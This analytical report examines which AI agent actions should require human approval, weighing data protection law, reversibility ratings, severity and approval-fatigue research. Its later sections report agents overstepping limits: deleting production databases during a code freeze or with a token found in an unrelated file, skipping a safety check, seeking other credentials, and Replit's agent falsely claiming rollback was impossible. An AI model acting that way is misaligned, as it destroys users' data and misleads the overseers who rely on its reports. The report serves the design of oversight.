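Article 22 and California's rules cover only decisions that no person has meaningfully reviewed. The developer is still deciding whether to involve anyone, so the table assumes that the agent would act alone. It also assumes a company that does business in both states and is large enough for California's rules to apply. An action meets the reversibility test if it is rated R2 or higher, the levels at which Waghmare and Sufi's software requests approval. It meets the severity test if a plausible mistake could seriously harm someone before anyone corrects it.

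| Action | GDPR | Colorado | California | Reversibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarise customer records** | No | No | No | R0 | Low |
| **Edit a file under version control** | No | No | No | R1 | Low |
| **Delete a production database** | No | No | No | R4 | High, for the company |
| **Email a customer** | No | No | No | R4 | Low |
| **Post an internal report publicly** | No | No | No | R4 | High, for the company |
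| **Make forty €20 purchases** | No | No | No | R2 | Moderate, for the company |
| **Reject a rental applicant** | Probably | Yes | Yes | R1 | High, for the applicant |
| **Rank job applicants for a manager** | Depends | Yes | Depends | R0 | High, for the applicants |
| **Suspend a courier's account** | Probably | No | Probably | R3 | High, for the courier |
| **Grant another agent a credential** | No | No | No | R3 | High, for the company |

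The first two actions meet none of the tests. For example, an employee preparing for a sales call might ask for a summary of a customer's past orders. The summary doesn't change or decide anything. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the similar example of summarising a meeting, which is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone.

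A programmer can usually restore an edited file from its earlier version. Waghmare and Sufi undid ordinary saved changes in Git without trouble, but when they did the same while merging two versions of the code, Git lost its record that the merge was under way.

### The rejected applicant and the deleted database

The landlord's agent rejects an applicant by changing one database field from "pending" to "rejected". Colorado's and California's rules both list housing. The European guidelines don't mention private renting, but the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) includes access to housing among the effects an organisation should consider. Its examples of decisions include a lettings platform accepting or refusing people after analysing their letting history, payment behaviour and ratings from previous landlords. This is draft guidance on British law, so it doesn't settle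 the question in the EU, but the effect condition is nearly the same in British and EU law.

The software treats this as an ordinary R1 change as long as the database keeps the old value, so the agent can act first and notify the landlord afterwards. The ICO draft gives developers the opposite instruction for the same field, because a person's involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision and while someone can still change it.

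The result also depends on which tool the agent uses. Waghmare and Sufi put a general tool for writing to a SQLite database in R4, and in their tests its changes took effect at once, so a later command to cancel them did nothing. An agent that used this tool to reject the applicant would have to ask first, but it would also have to ask before correcting her phone number. If a developer then changed the tool to save the old values, the rejection could drop to R1 and the agent would no longer have to ask, even though the applicant would be no better off.

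Deleting the production database may be the most damaging of the ten actions, but it meets none of the legal tests because it involves no decision about a person. Other parts of data protection law do apply. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations must protect the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of personal information, and deleting customers' records makes them unavailable. But this general security duty doesn't specify which tool calls need approval.

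A company that used only the legal definitions would let its agent delete the database without authorization, and one that used only the reversibility test could let its agent reject the applicant without authorization.

### What the UK regulator has said about agents

In its Tech Futures report of January 2026, the ICO expected agents to lead to more automated decision-making, because companies would use them to quickly automate increasingly complex tasks. The ICO also said that agents are not legal entities and that the organisations using them remain responsible for any mistakes the agents make.

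In one of the report's examples, which resembles the landlord case, a lettings company's agent assesses a potential tenant using incorrect information. An existing system may use only sources the company has approved, but the ICO warns that a future agent could choose its own from a vast number of data sets and draw further inferences from them. The company might then struggle to find the original error, let alone correct everything that followed from it.

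The UK's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, and the draft guidance followed in March. The ICO sets conditions for human involvement much like Colorado's, but applies them to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. If a landlord reviews one rejection in ten, the other nine are still solely automated.

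The guidance also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set. If a shop has decided which payment cards to accept, its software makes no separate decision when it declines other cards. Similarly, a landlord's agent that rejects applications for a flat that is already let is probably applying the landlord's rule. But an agent that weighs an applicant's eviction record is evaluating the applicant.

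Companies could stretch this distinction to cover a delivery platform that suspends every courier rated below 4.5, since the platform is also applying a number that somebody chose. But a rating is itself an evaluation of the courier, and the Dutch fine against Uber covered suspensions for low ratings.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked companies for evidence on how they handle data protection when they build or use agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document with six themes, including automated decision-making. The answers will inform a statutory code of practice, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

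The document isn't binding, and many of its questions concern how companies keep track of agents. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) highlights separation between sessions, tamper-evident logs and six-part agent IDs. Such records help an investigator work out which agent suspended a courier and why, but a developer can't use them to determine whether the agent should have asked first. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the authority's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. For now, British companies have useful examples but no official list of agent actions that need a person's decision.

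### The courier's contract

Suppose a delivery company's agent suspends a self-employed courier because his routes look fraudulent. The Colorado General Assembly's act doesn't cover this, because it excludes both independent contractors' work and fraud prevention.

In California the suspension probably counts, because the state's list includes independent contracting and a courier who can't log in has been denied work. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), a business may also have to carry out a risk assessment before using some kinds of automated processing based on systematic observation of people, including its independent contractors. Tracking couriers' routes to look for fraud could well qualify.

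The European position is similar to California's, although Uber's appeal could change it. The ICO draft gives the example of an automated system freezing a bank account over suspected fraud, which can be a significant decision because it affects the person's finances and has knock-on effects elsewhere. Colorado's fraud exclusion covers much the same activity.

A courier in Denver and one in Los Angeles could therefore lose the same week's income for the same reason, but only the one in Los Angeles would be subject to a "significant decision." Colorado's legislators may have wanted to limit which businesses had to send notices and explanations. That gives a delivery company no reason to make its approval rule depend on the courier's contract, because he needs the income whatever his contract says.

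The reversibility test works better here than for the rental applicant, because Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for changes to people's access, which puts the suspension in R3.

### What the manager does with the ranking

An agent that ranks 200 job applicants for a manager produces only a list. The software would class this action as R0, but Colorado's act covers the ranking if the manager uses it.

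Under the GDPR and California's rules, the answer depends on how the manager uses the list. If she reads all 200 applications and treats the list as one opinion, she makes the decision. If she reads only the top ten, the agent has in effect rejected the other 190, even if none of them receives a refusal. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions includes the example of a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency, which counts as automated decision-making if nobody meaningfully reviews the order.

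Many employers seem to misjudge this. The ICO spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but it shows that a tool's description is a poor guide to how people use it.

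In a contrasting example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The system's output may be just as influential as a ranking, but a person examines the evidence behind it before anything happens to the employee.

An approval prompt before the ranking would achieve little, because the manager asked for the list and would say yes. Stopping her when she tries to reject applications she hasn't opened would be more useful. The agent takes no action at that point, so a rule that covers only its tool calls wouldn't apply to those rejections.

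### Actions that are hard to undo but differ in harm

Emailing a customer a delivery date and posting an internal report on the company's website both fall in R4 because they disclose information to outsiders. A mistake in the email might waste the customer's afternoon, while the report could reveal the company's negotiating position to every supplier. The severity test separates the two, but a cruder check of whether the text is going to one existing customer or to the public would also separate them.

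An email can also carry much worse news, such as the refusal of an insurance claim. Colorado's act lists "communication of decisions" among the routine activities it excludes, provided they don't themselves materially influence the outcome. This is sensible, since the insurer's agent decided the claim before it wrote the email. A company that wants to protect the customer should require approval before the agent refuses the claim, and can then let it send the email.

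Like the shop's €20 refunds, the forty purchases add up. They total €800, which most companies could absorb but would still want to know about. The ICO describes agents that can buy things up to a set amount and must ask for permission above it. If the limit were €50 per purchase, the agent would never have to ask, but a €500 limit on the running total would stop it at the 26th purchase. Under the R2 policy, a user who hadn't approved a budget beforehand would get forty prompts.

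Granting another agent a credential, such as a password or access key, does no harm by itself. But Hsu and colleagues put it in A12, their highest class, because their description of an agent has to include what any other agent may do on its behalf. Approvals can likewise depend on what the credential allows. A key that opens one calendar for an hour might not need a prompt, while one that administers the company's cloud account should require one. The company can revoke a key quickly, but that doesn't reverse anything the second agent has already done with it.

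### Facts missing when the agent acts

The software intercepting the call doesn't have some of the facts that would settle a case. These can include whether the production database has a working backup and whether the file an agent is editing contains the formula for couriers' pay. An edit to that formula could matter more to the couriers than a single suspension. The company can supply these facts in advance by testing its backups and labelling the pay file.

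The courier's employment status is harder to determine, because lawyers may disagree about it and a court might not settle it for years. The company can avoid the question by treating employees and contractors alike.

Other facts don't exist yet, so software can't check them before the agent acts. When the agent makes its first €20 purchase, it may not have planned the other thirty-nine. Nobody knows how carefully a manager will read a ranking until she has read it, or what an agent will do with a new credential until it uses it. Software can still limit what follows, for example with a spending cap or a key that expires.

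Other facts concern the person affected, such as whether a rejected applicant has anywhere else to live, and a company could find these out only by asking intrusive questions. The ICO advises that when similar decisions affect some people significantly and others not, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart. Waghmare and Sufi are similarly cautious when they put unknown tools in R4.

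This works well for rental rejections, which are few enough to all go to the landlord, but badly for emails. Almost any email could upset or mislead a vulnerable customer, so a company that took the same approach would have to hold every one.

### Requiring one test or several

Seven of the ten actions seem to deserve a person's attention. The other three are the summary, the file edit and the routine email. The ranking should get that attention when the manager uses the list, and one approval could cover the whole budget for the purchases. A combined rule can be judged by how closely the actions it selects match these seven. The counts below treat "probably" as yes and "depends" as no.

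| Rule | Actions held | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Any legal test** | 3 | Rejection, ranking, suspension |
| **Reversibility** | 6 | Deletion, email, public report, purchases, suspension, credential |
| **Severity** | 6 | Deletion, public report, rejection, ranking, suspension, credential |
| **Any of the five tests** | 8 | All except the summary and the file edit |
| **At least two tests** | 6 | The same six as severity |
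| **At least three tests** | 2 | Rejection, suspension |
| **One legal and one technical test** | 3 | Rejection, ranking, suspension |
| **All five tests** | 0 | None |

Requiring authorization when an action meets any test catches all seven actions that need it, and the email is the only false alarm. But the table lists each action only once, so it doesn't show how often false alarms would occur in use. A customer-service agent might send thousands of routine emails for every database anyone asks it to delete, so almost all of its authorization prompts could be false alarms.

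Requiring two tests seems better if the severity test includes the losses of the applicants and the courier, because the rule then releases the email and misses only the purchases. If the company counts only its own losses, the severity test alone holds just the deletion, the public report and the credential. The two-test rule then misses the ranking as well as the purchases, and the rule that requires a legal and a technical test holds only the suspension.

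Counting the tests an action meets also gives the law too much weight. The three legal tests overlap heavily, so a housing decision can easily meet three tests, while deleting a database can never meet more than two. If Colorado added contractors to its list and removed its fraud exclusion, the courier's suspension would meet one more test even though the suspension itself hadn't changed.

A more basic reason not to require agreement is that the tests detect different harms to different people, so a positive result on either one should be enough. Agreement makes a result more convincing when two tests look for the same thing, such as the same disease.

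A better rule would have the software hold any action that meets either of two tests. The first covers decisions against a person and rankings of people in areas such as housing, credit or work, including contract work. The second covers actions that nobody can undo exactly, if a mistake could cost more than a modest amount, counting a series of similar actions together. The rejection, the ranking and the suspension meet the first test. The deletion, the public report, the purchases and the credential meet the second, as does the suspension if the company counts the courier's losses. The email meets neither, so it would go out without a prompt.

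Anyone can make a rule fit ten cases after seeing the answers, so a company would need to test this rule on its own agents' actions. The rule's main advantage is that the landlord doesn't have to estimate how much an applicant would suffer, and an engineer protecting a database doesn't have to identify anyone the deletion would affect. Its main weakness is that it depends on labelling. If nobody has marked the status field in the landlord's database as a housing decision, the agent will change it to "rejected" without asking.

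## What it costs to ask too often

Each false alarm takes a reviewer a few seconds. If there are many, reviewers may stop reading the prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue, and then approve harmful actions along with harmless ones.

### Delay, interruption and abandoned automation

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. In their example, a programmer's request that Claude Code reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file edit, command or call to another service. The programmer has to interrupt other work to answer each one.

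A single prompt doesn't take long to answer. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a trial in which the median decision on an ordinary prompt took 16 seconds. But asking about every call in Anthropic's sample could produce 124 false alarms for each useful prompt. At eight to 16 seconds each, those false alarms would take a reviewer about 16 to 33 minutes, plus the time needed to return to the interrupted task.

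The agent also stops while it waits for an answer, so a question asked at six in the evening may halt its work until the next morning. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving technology company whose research agents work overnight so that engineers can review the results in the morning. Anthropic also found that business customers who use Claude Code's auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those teams may already have been heavier users, so the difference doesn't measure how much work the prompts were preventing.

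Some people respond to frequent requests by skipping the permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes bypasses the checks altogether. Other people may stop using the agent. If a landlord has to approve every court search her screening agent makes, she may find it just as easy to read the applications herself.

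### How many users switch prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are broad ones that auto mode suspends, such as permission to run any Python command.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Telling the agent not to ask again before running a project's tests is a sensible way to remove a false alarm, but bypass mode removes the useful prompts too. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is a better measure of how often people switch prompts off completely. Some of those sessions may have run in a disposable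 environment where the agent could do little harm.

A small survey suggests that many people grant standing permission without wanting to. Before testing a new design on 16 users of AI agents, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked them how they dealt with permission prompts. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully.

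Turning prompts off can lead to harm. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command (some reports fell into both groups). In a separate case, a Cursor user turned off the coding tool's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these counts don't show how much risk a user adds by turning prompts off.

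### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on whether people notice a dangerous prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

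Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% with auto mode alone. In this setting, asking a person as well would have added many interruptions and almost no protection.

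The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't explain why testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have been in the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands. Part of the drop could also come from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been careless from the beginning.

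The artificial setting could have made the testers less careful, because they weren't protecting their own code, or more careful, because they knew they were being watched. People did much better in two other experiments. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action refused 60% of those that went beyond the task, and in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the unsafe actions. But people should have refused 7 of the 18 actions in the first experiment and 6 of the 12 in the second. Someone who sees a bad request every few minutes has more reason to keep looking than someone who sees one in a whole session. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous actions in general, though its test was closer to everyday use in that dangerous actions were rare.

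Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does interrupt some work. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.

The 89% also depends on what counts as dangerous. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and marked 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Auto mode stopped six of the 291. In one session it let the agent delete a folder in a project the user wasn't working on. Many of the 291 were probably harmless, and Li and colleagues were testing a rival design against their own definition of a boundary. But users can't rely on auto mode to enforce the limits of an earlier approval.

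Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

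### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people give plans more thought. They probably do, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, while a permission prompt may interrupt other work to show a line of code.

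But the two rates measure different things. Most commands are safe, so a user who read every prompt carefully might still reject only 3%. A plan can be safe but still be the wrong way to build a website, so rejecting it is often a way to ask for changes.

Rejecting a single command may also achieve little. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on another way, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend that products let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a refusal only makes the agent try another approach, a user may reasonably decide that refusing isn't worth the effort.

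Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could do so by hiding the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Programmers also review agents' finished work, and GitHub, a site where developers share code, keeps records of these reviews over much longer periods than one session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes written by AI agents. These reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, and in each one they could approve the changes, ask for revisions or just comment.

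Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

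Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely cause. They found that the size of the changes hardly varied, so the work hadn't become easier in that respect. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, which suggests reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely, so the decline in comments points to habit. This argument is not very convincing, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. The study shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they missed more mistakes.

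In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers resolved 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is therefore unlikely to reveal a problem.

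The programmers resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, so their attention didn't simply wear out. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the feedback probably helped, and people who approve agents' actions rarely get any. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

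People partly admit to the same pattern. Among respondents who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people are saving their attention for riskier requests. This can go badly if the dangerous request doesn't stand out, as Anthropic's testers show.

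### Alerts in medical records

Doctors have had a similar problem for much longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders that software showed to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. A clinician might be reminded that a patient was due for a vaccine, and could accept the reminder or carry on without it, much as a user can click "yes" without considering the warning in a prompt.

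Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one per visit. If a clinician accepted 20% of reminders when there were three per visit, we would expect 14% with four and about 10% with five. More than a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats went with a 10% drop in acceptance.

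The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Clinicians also didn't gradually stop responding to six newly launched reminders, as they would have if months of exposure were enough to wear them down. This suggests that the number of alerts people receive at once, and how many of those are redundant, matter more than how long people have been receiving them.

The study compared clinicians rather than changing how many reminders they got, so low acceptance could have caused the repeats, since a reminder that a clinician ignores may come back at the next visit. But removing repeats would be an easy change for agent products to try. If a user has already approved a supplier's address, the software doesn't need to ask about the same address on the next invoice.

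### Whether better prompts would solve the problem

Many prompts are bad. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. One could argue that people ignore prompts for this reason, and that they would read good ones however many there were.

Some evidence from medicine supports this reply. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that an alert aimed only at bacterial sinusitis raised the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. This was a before-and-after comparison, but other care for sinusitis hardly changed, so a general improvement in treatment is a less likely explanation. People can respond well to a quick prompt if it is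 relevant and tells them what to do.

The most direct test for AI agents is the trial in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Its 80 participants each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| **The exact details of the action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
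| **Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| **The same information, organised around the consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the trial, better prompts more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the trial was too small to show that organising that information around the action's consequence reduced them further. But the best prompt took twice as long to answer as the simplest one and was considerably more demanding. People still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they refused slightly more of the safe ones. Each person made only 12 decisions, too few to reach the point where Anthropic's testers did worst, so the trial can't show whether people would still read a detailed prompt the fiftieth time.

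Li and colleagues tried to make each answer more useful by letting users set narrower lasting permissions. An ordinary prompt might offer "Always Allow" for a search tool, which lets the agent search the whole computer. Their version lets the user allow searches only in a particular folder, and asks again if the agent goes outside it. In their experiment with 16 people, participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The narrower permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's calls, so the software didn't have to ask about them. Fifteen participants preferred the new design. It is a promising way to reduce repeated prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that people read the remaining ones more carefully.

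Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt. It compared three ways of handling the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for.

| How people controlled the agent | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved every action** | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| **Approved what a model referred to them** | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| **Set standing rules first** | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s, including the rules |

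In the second group, the model removed eight harmless prompts and referred all seven overreaching actions to the user. This group didn't block more of the overreaching actions, which suggests that false alarms weren't the main reason people approved them. The group with standing rules did worst, even though participants had written the rules themselves. They had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the software asked them about.

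Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment isn't strong evidence against reducing the number of prompts in long sessions. Some of the overreach was also mild. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be happy for an assistant to do. Still, the experiment suggests that removing false alarms won't by itself make people judge the remaining requests well.

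Better prompts help people refuse unsafe actions, but they take longer to read, so a reviewer can answer fewer of them in the same time. With ten minutes a day for approvals, a reviewer could answer about 37 of the simplest prompts in the trial or 18 of the best. A company would do better to use those 18 on actions that could cause serious harm than to add more detail to prompts about reading log files.

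### When the reviewer's fatigue harms someone else

Programmers who approve a dangerous command may lose their own work, so they have a reason to keep reading approval requests. Anthropic's testers lost nothing by approving one, which makes the study less realistic for programmers but may make it more realistic for the landlord, who loses little when her agent rejects the wrong applicant.

None of these experiments asked people to approve decisions about tenants or job applicants, so nobody has measured how quickly reviewers tire of reviewing them. Some landlords will take more care because a person's home is at stake.

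Suppose 200 people apply for a flat and the agent finds eviction records for 12 of them. If the software asks the landlord to approve 199 rejections, she will probably approve most of them without checking. If it asks her only to compare the 12 records with the applications, she may well check them all carefully. But then no one would review the other 187 rejections, so any mistake the agent made about those applicants' income or references would go unnoticed.

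## What it costs to ask too rarely

The best-documented cases of agents failing to ask when they should have are deletions. The owner of a deleted database usually notices quickly, knows which agent did it and may complain in public, while an applicant wrongly rejected by an agent may not know there is anything to report. Public accounts therefore cover harm to the people who use agents better than harm to everyone else.

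### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

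According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file in the project contained clear instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin's screenshots suggest that the agent found what looked like an empty database and ran a command that sends changes to the database. The instructions couldn't stop the command because they were only text for the model to read. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent violated a freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce one.

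The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data he could still recover. An agent's own account is therefore a poor basis for judging whether its mistake is reversible.

A severity test would have held the command because it changed a live database. Waghmare and Sufi's software would probably have held it too, since it treats any unclassified action as irreversible. But if Replit had registered its rollback as a reliable way to restore the database, the deletion might have counted as R1, and the agent could have made the deletion and told Lemkin afterwards. A user who has ordered an agent to change nothing needs a rule that blocks every change, however easy it is to undo. The legal definitions wouldn't have helped, because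 the agent made no decision about the executives in the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases may protect users better than an approval prompt would, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully.

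### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

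The agent needed an access token to delete the data, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the data was gone in nine seconds.

Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. Railway's software accepted the request because the token was valid. The token identified the account but didn't show what its owner wanted. Crane complained that every such token had full access to the account. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens were available but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

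Crane's project had written safety rules. In its explanation afterwards, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Read literally, this rule didn't cover the request to Railway, which wasn't a Git command. A rule against destroying data by any means would have covered it, but would still have worked only if the model followed it.

Both the reversibility test and the severity test would have held the deletion if the software had applied them to requests sent directly to Railway. The reversibility rating would have depended on how the agent made the request, because Railway gave users 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made on its website but carried out deletions made through its API immediately. A developer who tested only the website could easily have put both kinds of deletion in R1. Railway has since extended the 48-hour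 delay to its API.

PocketOS's regular backups were on the deleted volume, so Crane first restored a three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest, but it later recovered everything. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. In hindsight the action belonged in R3, because the data could be recovered, but only with another company's help.

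An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that it held live data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a hurried user could have made the same guess. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A better prompt would name the database and the live service that depended on it. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email, so that the agent can't complete the confirmation itself.

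### A professor's lecture notes

Agents can also cause serious losses during trivial tasks. In November 2026, University of Chicago law professor William Baude issued a warning after Claude, assigned to renumber pages, deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

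Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, so a reversibility test might have allowed the deletion. That would have been reasonable if the software had first confirmed that Dropbox held complete copies. Checking the deletion against the original request would have been more likely to stop it, because renumbering pages doesn't require deleting a year of notes.

Baude's copies were kept with a separate service, so the agent's mistake didn't destroy them. PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume as the database, so a single request removed both. Before a company relies on backups to let an agent delete files without asking, it should check whether the agent can delete the backups too.

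### Workarounds after an error

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS both began when the agent ran into something unexpected, as did several cases from Anthropic. In examples adapted from its internal incident log, Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Another agent failed a safety check while releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped it. In a case that auto mode caught, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

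Anthropic distinguishes this kind of overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both, since it used a token it happened to find and assumed the volume mattered only for testing.

Software could watch for this pattern and, after an error, require approval before the agent uses a different token, sends data to a new destination or skips a check. It can detect all three without estimating how much harm might follow. The cases are too few, and too carefully selected, to show how many misses such a rule would prevent, but a company could find out by applying the rule to records of its own agents' sessions.

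In other cases, the scale of the action would be a better warning. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A simple limit on how many programs an agent may stop at once would probably have caught them too.

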